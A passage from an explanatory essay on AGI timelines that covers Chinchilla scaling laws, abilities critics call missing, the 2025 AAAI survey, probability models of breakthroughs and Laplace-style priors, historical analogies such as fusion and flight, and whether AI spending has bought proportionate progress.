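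There is still no general theory of why AI methods work. There was none in 2025 either, yet the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in the following months.

### What scaling laws predict

Alchemists could not calculate the result of an experiment before they ran it. AI developers can, at least for one important number. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute, which is the amount of calculation spent on training it. The best-known one takes its name from Chinchilla, a model that Hoffmann and colleagues built at DeepMind in 2022:

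*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

Here *L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a fragment of text). *N* is the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. The researchers estimated the other five quantities from more than 400 training runs.

*E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. No reader can be sure how a sentence that begins "My favourite colour is" will end.

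The term *A*/*N*ᵅ is the penalty for having a finite model, and *B*/*D*ᵝ is the penalty for training on finite data. Both shrink as their denominators grow, but ever more slowly, because the exponents are well below 1. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) gives the original estimates as *E* = 1.6934, *A* = 406.4, *α* = 0.3392, *B* = 410.7 and *β* = 0.2849. For a model of Chinchilla's size, and for one with ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data, they give:

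| | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability of text (*E*) | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Penalty for finite size | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Penalty for finite data | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Loss (*L*) | 1.92 | 1.81 |

Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*, so the larger model needs about 100 times as much. This extra compute halves the part of the loss that training can remove. On average, the smaller model's uncertainty is equivalent to a choice between about seven equally likely tokens, and the larger model's to a choice between about six. Whether this improvement is worth the money depends on what else comes with it.

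The formula passed a practical test. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an earlier law from 2020 had favoured models that were too large and trained too briefly, because the researchers had extrapolated from unfinished runs. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a smaller model trained on more data would do better with the same compute. Their model, Chinchilla, had a quarter of the parameters of DeepMind's previous model, Gopher, and scored 67.6% on the MMLU exam, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

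The constants are less certain than their four decimal places suggest. When *Chinchilla Scaling* refitted the formula to 240 of the data points, *β* came out at 0.37 instead of 0.28, and *E* also changed significantly. With the new *β*, ten times as much data divides the penalty for finite data by 2.3 instead of 1.9. Nobody knows why the loss follows such a formula. Simon and colleagues list several candidate explanations, but none can predict the exponents for realistic models.

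A bigger limitation is that the formula has no term for abilities. A developer who knows that the loss will fall from 1.92 to 1.81 still can't tell whether the new model will be able to debug a program or plan a journey. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed published attempts to predict performance on particular tasks from the loss of smaller models. Performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Some abilities appeared suddenly, some got worse in larger models, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

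Part of this irregularity comes from how people score the tasks. Suppose an answer counts only if 20 tokens in a row are right. A model that gets each token right 80% of the time will answer correctly about 1% of the time, and one that gets each right 95% of the time will answer correctly about 36% of the time. Smooth improvement in the underlying skill can therefore look like a sudden jump in test scores. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) notes that a better choice of measure reduces the irregularity without eliminating it. It also cites evidence that loss tracks ability across models of different sizes and designs, as long as they all train on the same data. Companies often change their data, which may be one reason predicting performance on tasks "remains a challenge", as *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) puts it.

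The Chinchilla formula also covers only initial training, while recent gains have come increasingly from what developers do afterwards. More importantly, nobody knows what value of *L* general AI would need, or whether any value would be enough. So although AI has a law that helps developers plan the next training run, it is of little use for predicting when general AI will arrive.

### Which abilities are missing?

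Three well-known researchers said in 2025 that current methods would not be enough for general AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research. Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, had told Patel a month earlier that agents did not yet work well and that fixing them would take about a decade. LeCun went furthest, calling language models a dead end on the way to human-level AI, and left Meta to found a company that would take a different approach.

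LeCun's views show that the two claims in the proto-science charge, that the field lacks a theory and that it has taken the wrong direction, are independent. In 2017 he defended deep learning against the first claim, and in 2025 he was perhaps the most prominent critic of its direction.

Five missing abilities come up repeatedly in these discussions. Karpathy stressed continual learning the most. An employee who hears something on Monday still knows it on Friday, but a model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it can keep new information only as text in its context or in a file of notes. The results from 2026 are mixed. The best models can now work out the rules of most of the small, unfamiliar worlds in ARC-AGI-3 as they explore them, but practice did not improve the models' play in the board-game test that Epoch AI listed.

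Sutskever's main concern was data efficiency. He said models generalise dramatically worse than people, who learn from far fewer examples. A child has heard or read perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13. Chinchilla trained on about 10,000 times as many (1.4 trillion tokens, or about a trillion words), and frontier models have since trained on even more. These models have become much better at picking up a rule from a handful of examples, as their scores on ARC-AGI-2 show. But they can do this only after their initial training, so it doesn't show that the training itself needs less data.

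LeCun regards planning as one of the central gaps in current AI systems. The Decoder also lists long-term planning among their weaknesses, along with continual learning and understanding of the real world. Planning has improved a lot since 2025. An agent can now finish half of METR's 27-hour software tasks, which it could not do without some ability to plan. But GPT-6 Astra still wins far less often than the best human players at the highest difficulty of Slay the Spire, so planning outside software may still be weak.

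Karpathy, who used to run the AI team behind Tesla's driver-assistance system, also stressed reliability. In his experience, going from 90% to 99% takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. Sutskever gave the example of a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. The best models of late 2026 still get some of the easy questions on Humanity's First Exam wrong when asked them repeatedly.

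The last of the five, learning from video, is LeCun's own programme. He argues that a four-year-old has taken in far more data through the eyes than a language model gets from text, and that this is how people learn what objects do. In 2025 his group at Meta trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video. After only 62 more hours of robot recordings, it could control a robot arm to pick up and place unfamiliar objects. The failures of language models in 2026 fit his view. They make most of their mistakes on easy questions when reading pictures, and they can hardly load a dishwasher. But they have improved at robotics without his methods, so even if he is right about what they lack, he may be wrong about how to fix it.

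Karpathy soon revised one part of his view. In October 2025 he had called agents disappointing. In January 2026 he wrote that they had gone from doing about 20% of his coding in November to about 80% in December, and that they had crossed a threshold of coherence. This concerned programming and not continual learning, so much of his original argument is unaffected. But it shows that an expert's judgement of what "doesn't work" can go out of date within months.

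The number of missing abilities may differ from the number of missing discoveries. Better memory might supply both continual learning and some of the missing reliability, or continual learning alone might need several new ideas. "Nobody knows the next steps" is an exaggeration, since each of these researchers could name one, and LeCun is building a company around his. But the field hasn't agreed on which steps are necessary, and it lacks evidence that they would be sufficient. In this respect it does resemble Kuhn's rival schools, though what that implies about when general AI will arrive is a separate question.

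### The AAAI survey

The figure that sceptics cite most often comes from a survey in which 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, published the survey in March 2025 with the report of its presidential panel on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, the sample was 475 people, of whom 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies.

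This is good evidence that most AI researchers, or at least most academic ones, did not think that continuing with existing methods would be enough to produce general AI. It agrees with Field's survey, in which only 27% thought that existing machine-learning methods could produce AGI. But the question was about method, not timing, so a respondent who expected one more breakthrough in 2027 and general AI in 2028 could honestly have answered "very unlikely".

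It is also unclear what counts as a current approach. Since the survey, companies have greatly extended training by trial and error, given agents better tools and had them work in teams. People could disagree about whether this is scaling up what existed in early 2025 or the new idea that was missing.

Another result is ambiguous in the same way. The Decoder reports that 60% of respondents expected human-like thinking to require methods that are at least half symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic, as the AI of Dreyfus's day was. The mathematical agents of 2026 write proofs in Lean, and a program then checks every step by explicit rules. Whether this confirms the prediction depends on whether a tool the model uses counts as part of its thinking.

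The respondents also answered when the best models had a time horizon of about an hour and scored close to zero on the newest ARC-AGI test. Some would probably answer differently now, though it is not obvious in which direction. Progress since then removes a reason for doubt for anyone who thought planning would be impossible without new methods, but it does little to address worries about continual learning.

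### Steam engines and gold

Good examples support LeCun's reply to Rahimi that engineering usually comes before theory. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, and steam engines improved before anyone had explained heat. Sadi Carnot published in 1824 the first theory of how efficient such engines could be. Simon and colleagues add that inventors developed the aeroplane partly by trial and error, which gave scientists a reason to work out aerodynamics.

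But these are examples of machines that worked. Alchemy was also practice without theory, and it produced useful discoveries but never made gold. The history of technology shows that a missing theory need not stop progress towards a goal, but not that a particular method can reach a particular goal.

An engine builder could measure his progress by weighing the coal and water his engine used. If a new engine used half as much coal, it was clearly closer to the one he wanted. Alchemists had no comparable measure. Dreyfus imagined one protesting that he had at least produced many beautifully coloured solutions, but these did not show that he was any closer to making gold.

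AI researchers have many ways to measure progress, but people disagree about whether any of them measures the distance to general AI. Mitchell's objection that narrow successes may not lead to general AI applies to puzzle scores. Paid work is harder to dismiss, because an agent that completes 16% of a set of freelance projects to a professional standard is already doing part of what general AI would do, and one that completed 50% would be doing more of it. In this respect AI is more like the steam engine. The comparison with gold would still hold if general AI needs an ability on which successive models show no improvement at all.

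A lack of theory also does more harm in some kinds of work than in others. Windows on Theory compares cryptography before its modern theory to alchemy. A cipher that nobody has broken so far may be broken tomorrow, and its users can rule that out only by understanding why it is secure. Reliability in AI is a similar problem, because a developer who doesn't know why a model succeeds has to find its rare failures one at a time.

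Carnot's theory also gave engineers an upper limit on the efficiency of any heat engine, which they could not have found by tinkering. The limit depends only on the temperatures between which the engine works. There is no comparable result for neural networks, so nobody can calculate whether present methods will stop short of general AI.

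## If the next steps are unknown, will the wait be long?

If present methods can't produce general AI without discoveries nobody has made yet, the wait may be long, as many people would conclude, but it may also be short. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* argues that language models have made no progress on a list of basic problems, but concedes that the time needed to solve each one is hard to predict. A simple model gives an idea of how likely a long or a short wait is.

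### Breakthroughs at random

Imagine that breakthroughs arrive at random, like phone calls, but at a steady average rate of *λ* per year, and that each one supplies something general AI needs. The chance of getting at least *k* of them within *t* years is

1 − e^(−*λt*) × (1 + *λt* + (*λt*)²/2! + … + (*λt*)^(*k*−1)/(*k*−1)!)

Everything after the first minus sign is the chance of getting fewer than *k*. For a period of five years, the model gives:

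| Breakthroughs missing | One every eight years | One every four years | One every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 46% | 71% | 92% |
| Two | 13% | 36% | 71% |
| Three | 3% | 13% | 46% |
| One, two or three, all equally likely | 21% | 40% | 70% |

Someone can therefore be certain that general AI needs at least one more breakthrough and still think it has a 40% chance of arriving within five years. Doubling the rate of discovery, which might happen if AI speeds up research, would raise that chance to 70%.

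These inputs are guesses, and people don't even agree on what counts as a breakthrough. If the last two were the transformer (the 2017 network design behind most language models) and the training method that let OpenAI's o1 reason at length in 2024, they came seven years apart. At that rate, the 40% falls to 24%. The number of missing breakthroughs matters even more. If each of the five abilities that critics most often call missing needs its own breakthrough, and one comes every four years on average, the chance of having all five within five years is under 1%, and the average wait for all five is 20 years. So the model can also produce a long wait, but only if we assume that many breakthroughs are missing or that they come slowly.

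The model also leaves out the time between a discovery and a working system. ChatGPT, for example, appeared five years after the transformer. The delay could be shorter if the missing idea works with what companies already build. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that general AI will very likely use neural networks and probably deep learning, even if it needs a "new paradigm". In that case, much of today's hardware and engineering would presumably carry over.

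Not knowing the next steps makes both a very short and a very long wait more likely, so it is a reason to doubt any confident date for general AI, including a late one. For example, one forecaster might know that exactly two breakthroughs are missing, while another thinks one, two or three equally likely. If breakthroughs come every four years on average, both forecasters expect an average wait of eight years. But the first puts the chance of waiting less than two years at 9% and more than 20 years at 4%, while the second puts them at 17% and 6%. If the second forecaster also can't tell whether breakthroughs come every two, four or eight years, those chances become 19% and 12%.

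### What seventy years of failure imply

One could try to infer the rate of discovery from the past instead of guessing it. AI became a research field in 1956, at a workshop at Dartmouth College, and 70 years of research have not produced general AI.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such cases. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession treats each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes at the start that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If *n* trials have all failed, the chance that the next one succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2), and the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is

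*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

With years as the trials, 70 failures give a chance of 10/81, or about 12%, that general AI arrives in the next ten years.

But progress may depend on the amount of research rather than the number of years. If a trial is a fixed amount of research, and the coming period includes as much research as all of history so far, then *m* equals *n* and the chance is about 50%. If total research to date grows by 11% a year, that period will last less than seven years.

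We could instead define a trial as a doubling of all the research done so far. At 11% growth a year, the total has doubled about ten times since 1956 and would double once more in the same seven years. After ten failures, the chance that this next trial succeeds is 1/12, or about 8%. The two calculations differ only in how they define a trial.

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, examined this problem in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021). He defined general AI as AI that can do human cognitive work for no more than the cost of human labour. Changing only what counts as a trial moved his estimate of the chance of general AI by 2036 from 14% to 71%. The 71% came from counting each year of one researcher's work as a trial. He rejects that definition because it ignores the possibility that discoveries get harder to make. It also implies that after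 a thousand years of exponentially growing research without success, we should be as confident as ever of success in the next year. He prefers to count each 1% increase in total research as a trial, which works much like counting doublings. The 50% figure above therefore rests on an assumption that is hard to defend.

Laplace's rule has another flaw. It gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, whatever counts as a trial. Someone who applied it in 1956, with years as trials, would have given general AI a 50% chance of arriving within one year and a 91% chance within ten. With months as trials, the ten-year figure would have been 99%. Davidson gives a simpler example in his shorter *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*. The rule implies that a building that has stood for one month will probably stand for about one more, although we know most buildings last for many years.

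### Starting from a more sensible guess

Davidson's remedy is to replace the 50% with a first-trial probability of 1/*N*, based on how often comparable projects succeed. He calls the result a semi-informative prior, because it uses some background knowledge but nothing about how AI works. After *n* failures, the chance for the next trial is 1/(*N* + *n*). (The framework has another setting for how strongly to react to failures, which he usually leaves at Laplace's value.)

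To choose *N*, he considered several kinds of precedent. Scientific fields often achieve very ambitious goals within a few decades, which suggests a fairly high chance. Technologies that transform all of work and society are much rarer, and he counts only two good candidates in 10,000 years, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. He settled on a first-year chance between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure. Applied to the ten years from the end of 2026, with years as trials, his formula gives:

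| Chance assumed for the first year | Yearly chance after 70 failures | Chance within the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/72 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 1/170 | 6% |
| 1/300 | 1/370 | 3% |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,070 | 1% |

In the bottom row, 70 years of failure have hardly changed the forecast. Someone who thought in 1956 that general AI had a 1/1,000 chance of arriving each year would not be surprised that it hasn't arrived, so their forecast is low today almost entirely because it started low. Davidson therefore rejects the argument that such a long run of failure makes general AI very unlikely soon. In his framework, the failures up to 2020 can't by themselves push the chance of general AI by 2036 below about 5%. They mostly lower the forecasts of people who were very optimistic at the start.

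His central estimates of the chance by 2036 were 4% when he counted each year as a trial, 8% when he counted increases in research, and 15% when he counted increases in the computation used to train the largest system. Overall he put the chance at 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. He also calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if general AI had not arrived by 2025. It had not, but AI companies have spent more than he assumed. His cautious scenario assumed the largest training run would cost $100 million by 2036, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that.

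More importantly, the framework by design leaves out everything AI has achieved. It describes what a person should believe if they had lived in isolation since 1956 and heard only how much research and computation went into AI each year and that general AI did not yet exist. The result is a starting point, and someone who knows what the models of 2026 can do should adjust it.

The sceptic can use the same mathematics to get much lower probabilities than those in the random-breakthrough table. Suppose general AI needs two separate achievements, and each has resisted 64 years of work. Laplace's rule gives each a 20% chance by 2036, so the chance of both is 4%. If three are needed, the chance is 0.8%. These probabilities are lower because the sceptic infers the rate of discovery from a record of total failure instead of assuming one breakthrough every four years.

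Davidson points out that this calculation depends heavily on the achievements being independent. Even if researchers had already solved 997 of 1,000 problems, that would not raise the model's estimate of their chances on the last three. Researchers have also worked on some of the missing abilities for much less time than on AI itself. If they had worked on two of them for only five years, Laplace's rule would give a 39% chance of solving both within the next ten. That figure is no more trustworthy. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* warns that the rule does particularly badly when the record is short and other knowledge suggests a long wait.

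### Nuclear energy, flight and fusion

Short waits have sometimes surprised leading experts. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in *The Times* and soon thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each split atom releases particles that split others. He didn't know which element would sustain one, and his experiments with beryllium and indium failed. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann made the missing discovery in Berlin in December 1938. While trying to make elements heavier than uranium, they found they had split uranium atoms instead. Four years later, Enrico Fermi's team, which included Szilard, started the first reactor in Chicago.

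People close to the work can make bad forecasts too. Wilbur Wright recalled in 1908 that he had told his brother Orville in 1901, after disappointing glider tests, that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers then built a small wind tunnel, tested many wing shapes, and flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903.

Fusion power, which would release energy by joining light atoms, is the best-known case of a long wait. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted at a United Nations conference that scientists would learn to control fusion within two decades. The basic physics was already known, and the hydrogen bomb had shown that fusion could release enormous energy. But hot gas proved much harder to confine than expected, partly because it became unstable in ways that researchers discovered only after building machines to hold it. In December 2022 an American laboratory for the first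 time got more energy out of a fuel pellet (3.15 megajoules) than its lasers had delivered to it (2.05 megajoules). The lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, and fusion still does not supply anyone with electricity.

In these cases, whether researchers knew the next steps was a poor guide to how long the work would take. Rutherford's contemporaries built a reactor nine years later, even though they had lacked an essential discovery. Fusion researchers knew what reaction they wanted and have worked on it for over 70 years.

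But three cases prove very little, because people choose them with hindsight. Rutherford's remark is famous because he was wrong so soon, and nobody repeats the remarks of experts who correctly said that something would take fifty years. A fair test would use a list of cases made before anyone knew the outcomes. Davidson suggests testing his method on the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter in the 20th century, but he did not do so.

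### Obstacles that nobody has met yet

The long wait for fusion suggests the sceptic's best reply, which comes from the software engineer Steve Newman. Researchers may be able to name only a few missing breakthroughs because they haven't got far enough to see the rest.

In late 2024, Newman argued in Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward* that people judge AI on tasks it can already attempt. For example, they ask whether it can pass the bar exam rather than whether it can practise law. They rarely ask how well it manages a class of eight-year-olds or sorts out a struggling team, because it would make no sense to give it that work. Until a system can attempt a kind of work, we can't learn from its performance what obstacles that work involves.

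He imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold in downhill skiing, then in gymnastics, swimming and climbing. It seems about to win everything, until someone notices that it has never faced an opponent, worked with a teammate or touched another athlete. It relies entirely on plans made in advance, so tennis, volleyball and wrestling may each require abilities that nobody had reason to think about while it was winning.

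Newman made a related argument a year earlier, in Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*. People discover some problems only gradually, because they have to solve one part before they run into the next. A driverless car must stay in its lane before its makers can learn how it handles windblown rubbish, and it must handle rubbish before it can drive far enough to encounter many fire engines. Progress can therefore make the remaining problem look larger. At the launch of GPT-5 in 2025, Altman said general AI would come when AI could learn continuously. In Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, Newman writes that he had never heard Altman mention that gap before.

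The random-breakthrough model can include hidden obstacles. Suppose breakthroughs still come every four years on average, but each has a 50% chance of revealing another obstacle that needs a further breakthrough. The average wait is then eight years, and the chance of finishing within five years is 46%. If the chance of another obstacle is 90%, the average wait is 40 years and the chance of finishing within five years falls to 12%.

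In both versions, new obstacles keep appearing until one breakthrough happens to be the last one needed. Each time an obstacle appears, the average remaining wait is as long as it was at the start. A few such disappointments are therefore compatible with a wait of either length, though a long run of them would suggest that many more lie ahead.

Newman says his argument is suggestive, not proof. It is also weaker now than in 2024, because AI has begun to attempt some of the work he had in mind. Agents take on whole freelance projects, and their failures have exposed specific obstacles, such as failing to check their own work properly. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), agents have also tried running a shop, a café and live events, and still struggle with such messy work.

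Some of the remaining barriers may have little to do with ability. A reader who commented on *AI is Racing Forward* pointed out that an AI with access to a team's emails and messages might diagnose its problems quite well, and that the obstacle is mostly people's reluctance to grant access. Work that AI hasn't been tried on could be easier than it looks. But the Remote Labor Index left out teamwork and long-term roles, and for such work Newman's argument is as strong as it was in 2024. That argument is a good reason to allow for more missing breakthroughs than anyone can name, and so to give more weight to long waits, but it can't show that there are many.

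### Are we really that ignorant?

In *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018), Tobias Baumann argued against people who gave general AI a 10% chance within ten years simply because the future is so uncertain. If ignorance justifies 10% for general AI, he argued, it also justifies 10% for advanced nanotechnology, a major nuclear catastrophe or the collapse of the world's financial system. With twenty such events, each independent and given a 10% chance, there would be an 88% chance of at least one within ten years, and historically such events have happened less often than that.

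Baumann thinks we know enough to estimate the wait from how fast AI is improving, how technologies usually develop and how hard general intelligence seems to be. On that basis he put the chance of general AI within ten years at no more than 1% to 2%.

He is right that ignorance doesn't justify any particular number, and this applies to the 40% from the random-breakthrough model too. Someone who considers one, two and three missing breakthroughs equally likely has ruled out ten, and needs a reason for that. But general AI differs from many of the strange events one could list. Davidson answers a similar objection by comparing general AI with turning lead into gold. For gold, one would start counting failures centuries earlier, take seriously the possibility that it can't be done, and note that hardly anyone is working on it. General AI is the explicit aim of a large and fast-growing field,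 and human brains show that general intelligence is possible.

Baumann also based his low estimate on the AI results he saw in 2018. He wrote that if general AI were close, he would expect ground-breaking results all the time, but he saw none comparable to DeepMind's program AlphaGo beating a Go champion in March 2016. He would have been impressed, for example, by a system that played many games well after training on only one. The models of 2026 don't quite meet that test, since they train on vastly more than one game. But a single model can now do well in the unfamiliar worlds of ARC-AGI-3, write software and steer a robot.

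Baumann's forecast runs until late 2028, so it may still prove correct. But anyone who applies his method to the evidence of 2026 should arrive at a higher probability than he did. A sceptic who uses the method to dismiss a short wait must argue that AI is progressing too slowly, and can't rely on the fact that nobody knows the next steps.

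## Has spending on AI bought proportionate progress?

Baumann's method depends on how fast AI is improving. The third premise of the argument from present difficulty is that large investment has brought disproportionately little progress, which is a reason to think AI is improving slowly. Whether this premise is true depends on how one measures progress, because the same spending can seem to have bought very little or a great deal.

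### What goes in

Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it spent nearly $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that US investment in data centres, computing hardware and networking reached 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share. That is more than $400 billion a year, though not all of it is for AI.

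Because prices change, it also helps to measure growth in staff and computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the leading AI companies doubled or tripled their staff each year from 2023 to 2025. The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate. The amount of new AI computing capacity that chipmakers deliver has grown more slowly than training compute since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year, after growing about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's November newsletter (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

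### What comes out

One measure of output is Epoch AI's combined benchmark score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI calculated that the record score has risen by about 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without that feature. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. If the record had risen by 14 points a year from the first reasoning model's score, it would have reached only about 167 by then.

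Another measure of progress is the cost of getting a fixed result. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. This is four times as fast as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as the fall for lithium batteries (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*).

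Individual cases differ widely from the average. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because many cheap models are small ones that developers trained to imitate larger ones, and these tend to do better on benchmarks than their general ability would suggest.

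Revenue is harder to inflate, because customers have to pay. Stewart (2026) reports in Epoch AI's October newsletter that in autumn 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year and OpenAI's at $40 billion. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025.

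| Quantity | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Staff of leading AI companies, 2023–2025 | 2 to 3 times as many |
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | about 5 times as much |
| Anthropic's compute spending | about 4 times as much |
| OpenAI's compute spending | about 3 times as much |
| New AI computing capacity, since 2024 | about 2.5 times as much |
| Revenue of leading AI companies, 2025 | 4.7 times as much |
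| Cost of a fixed benchmark score, since 2023 | a thirteenth |
| ECI record, since September 2024 | 14 points higher |

Measured by revenue, the return looks more than proportionate, since sales in 2025 grew faster than either company's compute spending is growing now. But the two companies' combined revenue is only about a quarter of US investment in computing infrastructure, and some of that revenue comes from start-ups spending investors' money. However, much of the infrastructure serves other firms, and companies build it to earn money over several years.

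The return on AI spending looks poor on the ECI, because companies multiply their spending every year and gain about the same number of points each time. But the scale is a convention. Globaia, a website that charts the index, explains that the index's makers set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and that only the distance between two scores is meaningful. Cunningham and colleagues define ability in their calculations as *e* raised to the power of the score, so a year's gain of 14 points multiplies ability by 1.2 million. Nobody would say that AI gets a million times better every year, but we can't work out the right number from the index alone.

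Time horizons make the index points more concrete. If METR's horizon for software tasks doubles every 3.6 months while the index rises by 14 points a year, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 4.2 points. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch's data that a doubling of training compute corresponds to about 4.5 points. The length of software tasks AI can complete has therefore grown roughly in proportion to training compute. This comparison combines two rough estimates, and it applies to software, where AI has improved unusually fast.

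### Research productivity

To test whether progress is getting harder, economists usually measure research productivity, which is the rate of progress divided by the research effort that produced it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb applied this measure to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They found that keeping up this pace took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 18. They also found falling research productivity in farming and medicine.

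A simple law describes this pattern:

*g* = *θ* × *R*^(*λ*) × *A*^(−*β*)

Here *g* is the yearly growth rate of a technology and *A* is the level it has reached. *R* is the research effort, and *θ* is a constant that depends on the units. The exponent *λ* measures the effect of adding effort at a given moment. It is below 1 if, for example, researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how much harder further progress becomes as the technology improves.

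If *β* is above zero, *A*^(−*β*) shrinks as the technology improves, so *R*^(*λ*) must grow fast enough to offset the decline and keep *g* constant. Exponential improvement therefore requires exponentially growing effort, and each doubling of *A* takes *β*/*λ* doublings of *R*.

A fall in research productivity doesn't by itself mean that progress is slow or about to stop. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled only about four times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings in the number of transistors. Research productivity fell over those four decades, yet chips came to hold more than a million times as many transistors.

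Research effort has had to grow much faster in AI than in chips. Cunningham and colleagues apply the same law to algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a developer needs less training compute to reach a given ability. They assume that efficiency triples each year and estimate that research effort, including staff and the compute for experiments, also triples. Each doubling of effort therefore yields only one doubling of efficiency. Because effort triples while the rate of progress stays the same, research productivity falls to a third of its level every year, a decline that took about 16 years in chip research. By this measure, the sceptic is right that progress in AI is getting much more expensive.

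The numbers are uncertain, as Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold. At 1.5-fold, each doubling of effort would produce little more than a third of a doubling of efficiency, and at tenfold it would produce about two doublings. But whichever estimate is right, research productivity would fall just as fast if effort tripled and the growth rate stayed the same.

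The law also implies that if research effort stopped growing, progress would continue but far more slowly. Suppose *λ* and *β* are both 1, and efficiency is tripling each year when the number of researchers and their compute stop increasing. The growth rate is then inversely proportional to efficiency, so efficiency rises by the same amount each year. After five years it would be 6.5 times as high as at the start, instead of the 243 times it would reach if it kept tripling. With both exponents at 0.5, it would be about 14 times as high.

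### The scaling paradox

Toby Ord makes a related complaint in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He points out that scaling laws show terrible returns on compute, even though AI companies celebrate them because a model's error falls smoothly as compute increases. In the best-known scaling laws, which OpenAI published in 2020, error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. To halve the error, a developer must therefore multiply compute by 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million.

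Ord found a similar pattern in OpenAI's 2024 results for its reasoning model o1. Each equal gain in accuracy on a mathematics competition required multiplying the compute by the same factor. Computer scientists usually take it as a bad sign when a method requires exponentially more resources for steady gains, because brute-force search behaves that way. Training compute rose about 70-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Ord notes that in most areas of life, people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources.

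The size of the improvement again depends on the unit. The 2020 formula predicts an error only 19% lower for GPT-4 than for GPT-3, yet GPT-4 scored nearly twice as high on the MMLU exam. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, the formula predicts that the error fell by about a third, while METR's time horizon grew more than a hundredfold. Some of these gains came from better data and post-training rather than compute, but a small fall in error has clearly accompanied large gains in ability.

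The compute needed to halve a model's error depends on the formula used and on what counts as error. A million times as much is one defensible answer. By the later Chinchilla formula, about 100 times the compute halves the part of the error that training can remove, but no amount could halve the total error of a model like Chinchilla.

Better algorithms also lower the cost. Ord cites estimates that compute grew fourfold a year while algorithmic progress cut the amount needed to a third, so effective compute grew twelvefold a year. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes less than six years, compared with ten at fourfold growth.

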